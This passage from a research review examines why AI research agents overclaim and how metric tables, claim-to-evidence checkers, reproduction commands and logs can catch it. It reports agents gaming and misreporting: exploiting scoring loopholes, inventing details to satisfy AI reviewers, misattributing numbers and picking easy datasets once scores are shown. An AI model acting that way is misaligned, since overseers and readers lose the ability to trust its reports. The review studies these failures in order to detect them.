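The scientists are also an imperfect standard, because they thought ideas that resembled their own were more likely to be true and were more willing to adopt them. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, it predicted which one a scientist would rate higher 62–69% of the time, depending on the quality being rated. For comparison, two human reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers they prefer 61% of the time. This shows that a model can learn expert taste, but not that a model trained on that taste would make fewer false claims, because nobody yet knows whether the hypotheses are true.

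### Familiar answers against new data

The strongest causal evidence with current models concerns cases where the data contradict something the model learned in training. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents running on several Claude and GPT models 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. The agents got the data files and could write code to analyse them. One question was which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels.

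For each question, Zhang and Li also prepared altered files. In some they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the gene. In others they reversed the evidence, for example by swapping two genes, so that the data supported a different option. They kept the wording of the question the same and used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. In other files they shuffled only the rows and labels, and the agents' answers hardly changed when given these files.

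With the original data, the Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly. With no data, they still answered 83% correctly. When the data supported a different answer, they followed the data in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%, usually without mentioning any conflict. In one run with the blood-vessel gene PECAM1 deleted, the agent noted that the gene was missing and then chose it because it was "the only option left".

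It can be reasonable to trust the textbooks over one dataset that contradicts them all, because the most likely explanation may be a labelling error. But a good scientist would still report the discrepancy. The agents also followed the data only slightly more often (67%) when the reversed result was biologically unremarkable, such as a change in cell-type proportions.

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The evidence was unchanged, but the agents could no longer recognise the genes. Their accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. When the data were reversed, the agents followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So the agents had already been able to analyse the data, but what they knew about the genes had been interfering. Removing the names also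 removes other clues, and Zhang and Li say that prior knowledge may not be the only explanation. Ten questions is also a small set.

An answer from memory can be true and still be an overclaim. If an agent writes "our analysis identifies PECAM1" when the analysis did not, a reader will count the paper as new evidence for a claim that rests entirely on earlier work. Models with more background knowledge may do this more often. Claude Sonnet 5 got every question right with the original data but followed reversed data in only 52% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and less accurate model, followed reversed data in 72%. With so few models, this pattern could be chance.

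The test has agents choose an answer, not write a discussion section. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) provides an example closer to a written conclusion. An agent received measurements from simulated worlds whose physical laws differ slightly from the real ones. In one world, air resistance grew with speed to the power 1.6. The agent's own fit gave a power of about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar law in which resistance is proportional to speed, on the grounds that this was simpler. The reported law still passed a test on unseen data, because the two laws make similar predictions over the range tested.

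However, the agent recovered an altered law of gravity in four of five attempts. In one attempt, it used the slow rotation of an orbit to rule out Newton's law. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, and only two of those used the ordinary laws meant for comparison, so the study does not establish how often familiarity leads the agent to the wrong law.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked on a much larger scale for cases where agents failed to revise their beliefs. Their agents completed more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, such as working out the structure of an unknown molecule from its spectra. For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step of the agent's written reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. In 68% of the sampled runs, the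 agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. The agent never changed a belief in 71% of them, and it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%.

The 26% may make the agents look worse than they are, because an agent whose first guess is correct has nothing to revise, and the percentage is a share of all the records, not just those where the evidence went against the agent. Unused results were also most common in routine workflows (82%), where ignoring an intermediate output may do no harm, and less common in tasks that required working out something unknown (60%). The labels seem reliable, since they agreed with expert labels about 96% of the time in a check of 25 records. But the models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all well behind current models. The study describes how agents reason and did not test whether ignored evidence led to overclaims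 in a final report.

### Many attempts, one report

An agent can easily try 50 versions of a method, then write about the one that worked. If the paper doesn't mention the other 49, readers will be too confident in the result, even though every reported number is real.

Some systems do this by design. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts from a published paper and its code and looks for an improvement. After the agent gets an idea working, it has up to 50 attempts to modify the code, often starting from the best version so far. This stage ends when a bug-free version beats the published method. The agent then runs ablations and writes the paper.

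Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements may be due to chance and might not carry over to other datasets. They submitted papers from an earlier version to Agents4Science, a conference with AI reviewers, which rejected them. The reviewers' complaints included small gains over the baseline and too little explanation of why the method worked. Selection is most misleading when gains are small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds the same weakness in research about agents. Most researchers run an agent once per task, and the small improvements they report are often within the normal variation between runs.

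Kamitani and Shirakawa explain why reporting the best of many analyses weakens the evidence. How strongly a convincing result supports a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting such a result if the claim is true divided by the probability if it is false. In their illustrative figures, a true claim gives a convincing result 90% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, so the ratio is 45. If the agent tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best, a false claim will give at least one convincing result about a third of the time, and the ratio drops to roughly 3. If one claim in ten is true, a convincing result from a single analysis raises the chance that the claim is true to 83%, but a convincing result picked as the best of 20 raises it to only about 25%.

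These numbers are invented, and an agent's attempts are rarely independent, so the real loss may be smaller, but there is still a loss. Human researchers had this problem long before agents did. Agents now make both the extra attempts and the persuasive write-up nearly effortless, while finding out whether a claim is true takes about as much effort as before. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that polishing a write-up cannot make up for this, because it brings in no new information about the world.

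They propose measuring how often the process produces convincing results when there is nothing to find. In the hospital example, someone could shuffle the records of which patients returned, so that the nurses' notes can't predict who returned, and have the agent repeat the entire project, including its choice of what to report. If it again writes that the notes help, the original paper is weak evidence.

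Agents can also find a version that scores well for the wrong reason. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of agents' solutions to AI research tasks. Most of them combined established techniques. Of the rest, more exploited a loophole in the scoring than introduced a new approach that held up. This comparison is slightly biased against the agents, because Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions and people then checked every one it had labelled as new, which could only shrink that group. An agent that reports a score from a loophole as an improvement is overclaiming, whether or not it recognises the loophole.

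Selection makes a result look stronger as a matter of arithmetic, and no experiment is needed to show this. It is less clear how much of the overclaiming in agents' papers comes from selection. Luo and colleagues' controlled tests showed that two systems let test scores affect what they report, but many of the failures in the previous section, such as papers that don't match their own code, have nothing to do with selecting the best result.

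### Revising to satisfy a reviewer

Jr. AI Scientist also revises its full drafts in response to comments from AI reviewers based on GPT-4o, which follow the review format of a major conference. It goes through this and other kinds of self-review three times. A typical comment is that "important parameter details are missing". The experiments have finished by then, so the agent can only change the text. It could look up the details in the code, state that it doesn't have them, or write something that merely sounds right. The last option would satisfy a reviewer that sees only the paper just as well as the other two.

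Miyai and colleagues compared 18 of the system's papers with their code and results. For one of the three starting papers, they judged the best version to be one an automated reviewer had scored 6. Two other versions had scored higher, at 6.25 and 6.5, but contained more invented or inaccurate numbers and claims. The risks the team lists from development include the manipulation of review scores and the difficulty of detecting descriptions an agent has made up.

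This is the weakest evidence for any of the explanations. It shows that a paper with more invented content can get a higher score, but it rests on a few papers. Miyai and colleagues also did not compare the system with a version that gets no reviews, so the invented content may already have been in the first drafts. Running the same system with and without the review step and counting unsupported statements in both sets of papers would settle this with fairly little work.

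An agent that reviews its own work may see nothing to correct. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports a test of agents that build statistical models. In one run, the agent's own validation gave a strong score to a model that the outside evaluation almost entirely rejected.

### What reporting rules can reach

Selective reporting is the easiest of these causes to deal with, because the agent's logs contain the attempts it left out. A rule can require the paper to list them, whatever the agent's reason for omitting them. A rule can also help with pressure from reviewers, by requiring any statement added during revision to cite a run and by allowing "we did not test this" as a reply.

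Questions with familiar answers are harder for agents. Zhang and Li had each agent state separately whether the data supported its answer. When the data were reversed, agents claimed full support from the data in only 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs where they followed the new data. The extra question therefore gave a useful warning that the answer alone did not. When the evidence was missing, letting agents answer that the data were insufficient more than halved how often they got credit for the original answer, without lowering their accuracy on the intact data. This option did not solve the problem of reversed data, where the files do support an answer and the agent has to accept it.

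*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) requires the agent to register every hypothesis with a probability and to link each change in that probability to a specific piece of evidence. Some hypotheses went from more likely than not to less likely than not, or the reverse, so agents under this rule do sometimes reverse their judgments. A reviewer can also see which results had no effect on the agent's view. But the record cannot ensure that the agent draws the right conclusion from a result.

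Ríos-García and colleagues think only training can do that. They base this partly on a comparison of two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), which made almost no difference to how well the agents did. But both scaffolds were general-purpose, and neither forced the agent to deal with contrary evidence, so the comparison is weak evidence about scaffolds that would. In their other, more persuasive test, they gave agents the opening steps of a successful run. On the harder tasks, this did not help until those steps made up almost the entire solution.

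A one-sided literature and approval training shape the model before anyone gives it a task. Instructions reduced overclaiming in Singha Roy and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate it, even when the agents also had the full documents. Removing the tendency would mean changing what the training rewards, and a developer could easily reward the wrong thing. When Zhang and Li asked LLM judges to compare runs on reversed data, the judges preferred the run that had ignored the data roughly nine times out of ten, because they were grading against the original answer. Using such scores as a reward would teach agents to rely on memory over their results. Asking the judges to grade whether the answer followed from the data reversed the preference in most cases.

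## Tying every reported number to the run that produced it

The first of the four safeguards is a metric table. The person commissioning the work decides most of its contents before the agent runs anything, and a script fills in the numbers afterwards. The agent can then write about the results without typing any of them from memory, so it is less likely to put a real number in the wrong sentence.

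### Building the table

Suppose the hospital asks for a metric table in its readmission study. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the first run, the hospital writes down the metric, the data split, the baseline and the number of runs. Here these are accuracy, the 1,000 held-out patients, the existing model, and five random seeds for each model.
2. The software that launches the runs numbers them in order and saves each run's code version, settings and results under its number. The agent cannot choose or reuse these identifiers.
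3. A script reads the result files and fills the table.
4. Each row lists the identifiers of the runs behind it.
5. The prose quotes only cells of the table. If the agent wants to mention another result, it has to add a row for it, with runs behind it.

The table might look like this:

| Model | Metric and data | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Run identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
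| Existing model | Accuracy, 1,000 held-out patients | 5 | 79.0% | 0.2 points | 78.8–79.2% | 1–5 |
| Model with notes | Accuracy, 1,000 held-out patients | 5 | 80.2% | 0.5 points | 79.6–81.0% | 6–10 |

The 81% from the earlier example is the best of five runs. If the agent wrote that the new model is 81% accurate, it would be presenting one seed's result as the model's usual performance. The mean is 80.2%, and the gain over the baseline shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. The standard deviations measure only the variation between seeds, not the variation from sampling patients.

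Fixing the number of runs in advance stops the agent from adding seeds until the average looks good. Numbering the runs in order makes omissions visible. If the table listed runs 1–5 and 9–13, a reader could ask what happened to runs 6–8. They may have just crashed, but the agent should report that. Little of this needs new software. *Position* (2026), which proposes that researchers submit experiment logs with their papers, notes that most machine-learning tools can already record them.

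The script can also be wrong. If it reads the standard deviation instead of the mean, the whole column will be wrong but the table will look normal. Someone should therefore trace at least one row back to the result files by hand. This takes far less time than checking a paper sentence by sentence, because checking the script once covers every number it inserts.

Some reported numbers do not appear in any result file because they are calculated from other numbers. The 1.2-point gain, for instance, is 80.2 minus 79.0. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) presents a protocol that marks a number as verified only when software can match it to a chosen source. The protocol does not yet cover derived numbers.

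*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system, data-to-paper, that labelled every number in the analysis output. The language model had to attach the matching label to each number it wrote in the results section. For a derived number, the model wrote a formula using labelled values and explained it. A program then checked that every number had a link and that the link led to the right value. In the finished paper, a reader could click from a number to its formula, then to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced it. If a value was missing, the model had to write "[unknown]", and the system then abandoned the paper.

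The program could check the links but not the words around them. A sentence could link correctly to the baseline's accuracy and still describe it as the new model's. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, has the same limitation. It comes with a file listing the source file and line for every number in the paper. Software has confirmed that each number matches its source, but a human check of the entries was still pending at publication.

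Missing links are more dangerous than broken ones. *AutoResearch* (2026) reports a simulation of a ledger that linked claims to evidence, some of which later became invalid, as happens when a new run replaces an old one. When a fifth of the links were missing, the ledger showed an error rate of zero, although the true rate was 20%. Software that enforces a metric table should therefore reject any number without a link, as well as test the existing links.

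### Possible, present or correctly attributed

Reviewers often get a finished paper without such a table and have to check its numbers. They can ask whether a number is arithmetically possible, whether it appears in the agent's files, or whether it comes from the experiment that the sentence describes.

| Check | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic tests, such as statcheck and GRIM | The paper | Wrong numbers that are possible |
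| Searching the files for the value | The result files | Real numbers from the wrong run |
| Matching the value and its context | Result files with descriptive labels | Flawed experiments that the paper reports correctly |

The program statcheck recalculates p-values from two other numbers that papers often report, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size). A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If a paper reports t = 1.90 with 30 degrees of freedom and p = 0.04, something is wrong, because the first two numbers give p = 0.07.

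*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985-2013)* applied statcheck to more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an error large enough that it may have changed the conclusion. In *statcheck*, Nuijten (2018) puts the program's accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, so false alarms cannot explain most of these inconsistencies.

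The GRIM test checks averages of whole numbers, which can take only certain values. In an example from *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016), 28 people rate a statement from 1 to 7, and their mean rating is reported as 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so 5.19 is impossible. Of 260 psychology articles, 71 had numbers suitable for the test, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean. Brown and Heathers requested the data behind 21 articles and received them for nine, all of which had a real reporting error.

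GRIM becomes less useful as samples grow. If the hospital had tested its model on 300 patients, an accuracy of 81.2% would be impossible, because 243 correct predictions give 81.0% and 244 give 81.3%. With 1,000 patients, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so the test cannot detect any errors. *GRIMMER*, a guide to the statistical software package scrutiny, describes an extension of the test to standard deviations.

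These tests need only the paper and take so little effort that there is little reason to skip them. They have also found many wrong numbers published by human researchers. But when an agent copies a number from the wrong run, the number is usually a possible value, so these tests won't catch it.

Searching the files for a reported number works little better, because an agent's files contain thousands of numbers and a short one is likely to appear somewhere by chance. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues made reported numbers wrong by changing their last digits, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

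### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a six-step program that checks whether a number belongs to the result it is said to describe. The program uses no language model, so its output is the same every time and anyone can see the reason for it. They ran it on papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of follow-up studies on open problems, which released the agents' files along with the papers.

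1. It collects the claims. It takes every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. With each number it stores the surrounding 160 characters or, for a number in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It collects the evidence. It reads only files that record results, such as data files and logs. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because writing a number in a note does not show that an experiment produced it. Each recorded value keeps its label and file path. The program sets aside bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, since a summary figure rarely comes from there.
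3. It matches the values. A recorded value u matches a reported value v with d decimal places if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ, which means that u rounds to v. For percentages it also tries 100 × u, so that 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
4. It compares the contexts. Let C be the set of words around the reported number and E the set of words that label the recorded one. The score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|), where C ∩ E contains the words they share and C ∪ E all the words in either. If a sentence has nine different words, the label has four, and three are the same, the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or 0.32. Long labels that share a few words with everything score low because they make C ∪ E large. The program keeps the best score, which must be at least 0.12.
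5. It tries ten decoys. These are false values that differ from the reported one by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction. The program scores each of them in the same way and computes p = (1 + the number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11, which must be no more than 0.1. If no decoy does as well, p is 1/11, or 0.09. A single one that does raises it to 2/11, or 0.18, so the real value has to beat all ten.
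6. It gives a verdict. A number that passes both tests is "certified". If no value matches, it is "untraced", and if there is a match but the program cannot identify the source, it is "unattributed".

In one paper, an agent wrote that the half-chain entropy, a measure of how strongly the two halves of a quantum system are entangled, rises to 0.8749 bits. Two recorded values round to that number. The better match is 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scores 0.38 and no decoy comes close enough to tie, so the program certifies the number.

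For another claim, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, the part of a model that condenses raw sensor readings. This value matches 24 entries, so a simple search would accept it. But the best-scoring entry is a configuration setting that someone chose before the experiment, not a measured result. That entry scores 0.11, and the program does not certify the number. Human readers agreed with the program in both cases.

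In the second case, 0.11 is only just below the threshold of 0.12. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before anyone had labelled any numbers, so they could not have chosen 0.12 to make this example come out well. Still, a program that relies on small differences in word overlap will sometimes be wrong.

### Where the wrong numbers came from

To test the program, people labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers without seeing its verdicts. They found that 45 were settings or other non-results. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right source, which left 53 unsupported numbers. Of those, 47 were misattributed values from elsewhere in the agents' files, and 6 had no source. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the program had certified. With an adjustment for this, misattributed numbers make up 81% of the unsupported ones.

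One paper credited its proposed method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. An error like this can reverse a paper's conclusion, even though an experiment did produce the number. Another paper gave 0.045 as the error of an encoder, but that value was a standard deviation from a different run. In a third, the only match for an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

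Some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that one cannot tell from the files alone whether any of the six was invented.

The same pattern occurred before research agents were common. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024) examined the numbers in summaries that GPT-4 and two early Claude models wrote of financial reports. Real numbers in the wrong context were the most frequent error for every model, and invented numbers were rare. But only one person labelled the numbers, the sample covered only 20 reports, and the models are now very old.

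Alfaqeeh and colleagues also reviewed the benchmark's own integrity verdicts, where mismatches between a paper and its code or records were again the main problem. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten seeds where the agent had run nine. The claim-to-evidence checker would miss both errors because it skips whole numbers. A metric table would catch the missing seed if the script counts the runs.

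All of this comes from one benchmark, and both labellers were members of the team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers, 15 labels stayed the same and the other five moved towards "wrong source", so if the labels are biased, they probably understate misattribution.

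### Using the verdicts

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with a plain search and an LLM verifier. They used Claude Opus 5.5 as the verifier and gave it the labelling guide, the passage and the three best-matching entries, which the human labellers had also started from. The three methods performed as follows on the 211 labelled results:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
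|---|---|---|
| Searching for the value | 158 | 50 |
| LLM verifier | about 150 | 19 |
| Claim-to-evidence checker | 78 | 7 |

The search is close to worthless, since it accepts nearly everything.

The checker certified 85 numbers and was right about 78, or 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the program was finished, it was right about 27 of 29. A certified number therefore deserves a fair amount of trust, but the checker certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers in a typical paper. The table shows about half because the sample includes extra certified numbers.

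A number that the checker did not certify may therefore still be correct. Of the 126 uncertified numbers, people traced 80 to the right source. A reviewer who treated all 126 as errors would catch 46 real errors but also flag 80 correct numbers. The checker usually misses correct numbers for reasons unrelated to honesty. A sentence that reports several numbers contains many words that do not match any one label. In a dense grid of similar results, some of the decoys may be real values with equally good labels. Sometimes a log line with a vague label scores higher than the correct entry.

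The LLM verifier has the opposite weakness. It recognised almost all of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, and misattribution is the error that reviewers most need help with. Using both methods works better than using either alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this on 129 numbers that were not used to tune any of the methods. The checker and the verifier both accepted 52 of these, of which 51 were traceable. Among the numbers that the checker left open, 80% of those the verifier accepted were traceable. That is accurate enough to decide which numbers a person should check first, but not to replace human review.

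The checker's two tests guard against different errors. Comparing contexts separates right from wrong sources, and it raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoy test did not raise that share further, but it cut the share of deliberately false values that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. A reviewer who worries only about misattribution could drop the decoys and certify more numbers, but would lose most of the protection against an agent that invents a plausible value.

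Across 99 papers, the checker certified 76% of the numbers reported by GPT-6 Astra (based on only four papers), 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. The benchmark's judge had rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as high as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge looked at two or three headline numbers per paper, which Opus 5.5 got right, and that many of its other numbers are hard to trace. They call this a hypothesis because they labelled too few of Opus 5.5's numbers to confirm it.

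### Whether requiring a table works

No one seems to have run a controlled test of requiring metric tables. A good one would give the same agents the same tasks with and without the requirement, then have people who don't know which is which trace the numbers in both sets of papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from result files, instead of retyping them, would remove most of the misattribution they saw. The mistakes they describe make this plausible, but they did not try it.

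*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this approach. It describes an agent that takes a research idea all the way to a paper. During the experiments, software stores every measured value in a registry that the writing agent can read but not change, and fills the tables from that registry. The software then compares every number in the draft with the values recorded for the same experimental condition. It rejects the draft if a number in the abstract or results has no match, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder.

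Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten topics, with and without this verification. For each topic they made three attempts and kept the best paper. With verification, 3 of the 10 papers scored high enough to count as accepted. Without it, 5 did, but 3 of those 5 contained values that don't appear in any record. The checks seem to have kept out papers that looked better than they were. A reviewer going by acceptance rates would have preferred the system without the checks.

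This is encouraging but weak evidence. With ten topics, chance could easily explain a rise from three to five. Liu and colleagues removed the whole verification step, so the effect of the tables alone is unknown. They also counted only values that were missing from the records, so they did not measure how often the system misattributed real ones.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a metric table by fixing whole claims in advance. Its software turns finished statistical results into a list of claims, each with its source, numbers, direction and strongest permitted wording. A program writes out the numbers, and the language model adds only the sentences that connect them. In a study of obesity and brain scans, for example, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between the obese and normal-weight groups, but only 8 did after adjustment for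 body-mass index. The software puts both figures into one claim, so the model cannot report the first without the second, as an agent could with an ordinary metric table.

Fan and colleagues compared fixing the claims first with using a fixed template for which the model chose the numbers. When they repeated the reporting on the same results, the template reproduced only 61.1% of the numerical content. Fixing the claims first raised that share by 37.4 percentage points for brain-imaging reports and by 20.5 for summaries of clinical trials. But this measures consistency, and a wrong number in the list of claims would reappear as reliably as a right one. The result shows that what a language model chooses to report varies a lot when nobody constrains it, which is a good reason to decide on the table's rows beforehand.

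### What a correct table leaves open

Every number in a table can be correct even if the metric does not suit the question. Suppose 15% of the hospital's patients return within a month. A program that predicts that nobody will return is then right 85% of the time, which beats both the existing model (79.0%) and the one with notes (80.2%). The table's reported gain of 1.2 points would be correct, but it would not show that both models are less accurate than this program. Choosing the metric in advance does not help if the hospital chooses a bad one, so someone who knows the problem should choose it.

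A results table can also be accurate but uninformative. In one of Liu and colleagues' test cases, the agent compared eight forms of cross-validation, a technique for estimating accuracy by repeatedly holding back part of the data. All eight showed a bias of zero because the experiment had broken down. The paper passed the numerical check because the zeros were real measurements, but they could not answer the research question.

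Undisclosed selection is harder to see. A row that lists five runs may be accurate even if the agent tried twenty versions of the model and reported only the best one. Gaps in the run numbers reveal the omitted versions if every experiment has to go through the software that assigns the numbers, but an agent that can also run code elsewhere can test versions without leaving a gap.

An interpretation can be wrong even when every cell of the table is right. Ifargan and colleagues read ten papers in which data-to-paper had chosen its own research question. The tables matched the analysis in all ten, but two papers had serious errors. In one, the system misinterpreted a correct analysis and drew conclusions beyond its scope, and the other rested on a faulty analysis. When the system repeated a published study of newborns in intensive care, it got the analysis right in all ten attempts but misinterpreted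 the results in two. These papers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before the system had its clickable links, so they are weak evidence of current error rates or of the links' effect.

Claims about causes are the most likely to lack a supporting run. The hospital's table would show higher accuracy for the model with notes, and the agent might explain that nurses notice warning signs missing from the other records. If that model also trained for longer, the extra training could account for the improvement. Testing the explanation would then require an ablation that trains for the same time without notes, and the table will include that run only if someone asks for it.

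## Requiring reproduction commands, code and logs

A metric table names the run behind each number, and a reproduction command lets someone else repeat that run and check the number. This requirement mainly deters fabrication, because an agent that never ran an ablation will struggle to supply a command that produces its result. It also makes the agent provide code that people can read.

### What goes into a reproduction command

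For the model with notes, the hospital's command needs seven items:

| Item | Hospital example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | Commit 4f2c9ab, an identifier for one saved state of the code | The agent may have edited the code since the run |
| Environment | A container, which packages the operating system and all the software libraries at fixed versions | A newer library may behave differently |
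| Data identifier | `readmissions-v2`, with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) | The rerun may use different patients |
| Seeds | 1 to 5 | Accuracy shifts for no visible reason |
| Exact command | `python train.py --config notes.yaml --seeds 1-5` | The reader has to guess the settings |
| Expected output | Mean 80.2%, lowest 79.6%, highest 81.0% | Nobody can tell whether the rerun succeeded |
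| Tolerance | 0.1 points on the mean | People can argue over any small difference |

A reproduction command should regenerate all the results behind the paper's claim. Suppose a model was run with five seeds, and seed 4 gave the highest accuracy, 81.0%. A command that ran only seed 4 would return 81.0% every time, and a reader might take this as confirmation that the model is 81% accurate. A command that ran all five seeds would also show the lower scores.

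The same code, data and seeds usually give nearly the same result, but results can differ slightly because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time. The hospital can set a sensible tolerance for these differences by running the command several times before anyone relies on it. The tolerance has to be much smaller than the effect being checked. The claimed gain is 1.2 points, so with a tolerance of 2 points, a rerun could pass even if the new model did worse than the baseline.

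A script can also print the right number without calculating it. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that looks for results an agent typed into its code instead of calculating them from the data. A simpler test is to run the command on slightly altered data. If the output doesn't change, someone should read the script.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate at least one stage of research, such as proposing ideas or running experiments. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The sample is small. The percentages also describe only what developers publish, so a client who asks for seeds and logs may well get them.

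### Rerunning, re-implementing and repeating on new data

People use "reproduce" for several different activities. Kohler and colleagues adopt a framework by the economists Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson, which distinguishes four:

| Activity | Data | Code | What success supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Same | Same | The files produce the reported number | Whether the code is right |
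| Re-implementing | Same | New, written from the description | The method as described gives the result | Whether the method suits the question |
| Testing robustness | Same | Changed in reasonable ways | The result does not depend on one choice | Whether it holds for other data |
| Repeating on new data | New | Same or similar | The finding extends beyond the first sample | Why the result occurs |

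A reproduction command covers only the first row. If the command fails, the package is incomplete or the number is wrong, and either way the agent has something to fix. Failures are harder to interpret further down the table. For example, if a second hospital finds no benefit from nurses' notes, the first result may have been due to chance, or nurses at the second hospital may write less informative notes.

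Rerunning an agent's code is not enough to check its report. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe a mechanistic interpretability experiment in which an agent identified the parts of a neural network that produce a given behaviour. It reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well those parts worked. Another agent repeated the experiment from the plan and code, without seeing the report, and got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. Rerunning that code would presumably have given 0.66 again. The full data gave a stronger result in this case, but an undisclosed subset could just as easily make a weak result look strong.

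### Re-implementing published studies without their code

Kohler and colleagues tested re-implementation on 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, had already confirmed that the original code and data gave the published results.

A language model first extracted each paper's methods and removed the numerical results. The agents received this description, the data, and copies of the results tables with empty cells, but could not see the paper or the original code. For each table, they wrote a new program to fill in the cells, and software compared their numbers with the published ones. The isolation was necessary because agents that could see the results in early trials often copied them.

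Kohler and colleagues mainly compared regression coefficients, which estimate how much an outcome changes with some factor. They report that 78–91% of the coefficients, depending on the agent, had the same sign as the original, compared with 68% for guessing "positive" every time. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, took about 35 minutes and cost $7.54 per paper, so a reviewer could afford to try it on any important paper.

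However, the 91% excludes coefficients for which the agent produced no number. The best agent produced numbers for 81% of all coefficients, so it got the right sign for about 74% of them (0.81 × 0.91). Some numbers were missing because the data packages were incomplete.

More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were also within 1.96 standard errors of the original. This margin is generous because standard errors describe how much a result would vary between samples, and both analyses used the same sample. An effect that was barely significant in the paper could shrink almost to zero and still count as a match. By a stricter standard, 43% of the coefficients were within 2% of the published value.

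The original code was known to work, so none of the mismatches came from code that failed to reproduce a paper's results. The largest share came from papers that described their methods incompletely or incorrectly. For example, one paper did not say how its data recorded party affiliation. The data used 200 for Democrats, but one agent assumed 100. Agents' mistakes were the second-largest category. A language model assigned these causes, so the exact shares are uncertain.

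Chance also affects whether a re-implementation matches the paper. Kohler and colleagues had two of the agents analyse 20 of the papers three times. Most tables got similar grades each time, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. A reviewer who gets a mismatch should therefore repeat the re-implementation before blaming the paper, then look for a detail missing from the methods section. If the result depends on a choice that the section leaves out, the paper needs to state that choice and perhaps draw a narrower conclusion.

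### Logs show the runs that the paper leaves out

A reproduction command regenerates the result that the agent chose to report, but a reviewer needs the logs to learn what else it tried. The audit by Luo and colleagues that compared papers with and without logs also tested how two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which results to report.

The agents had to build models that sort sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". Luo and colleagues invented the task so that the agents could not have seen it in training. They tested for four failures, changing one factor at a time.

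One experiment tested whether agents would choose easy datasets. The agents picked four of 20 datasets, which had random names and appeared in random order. In one version, they also saw the best existing score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18% of the time without these scores and 47% of the time with them. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, which was careless but didn't favor easy datasets because the order was random.

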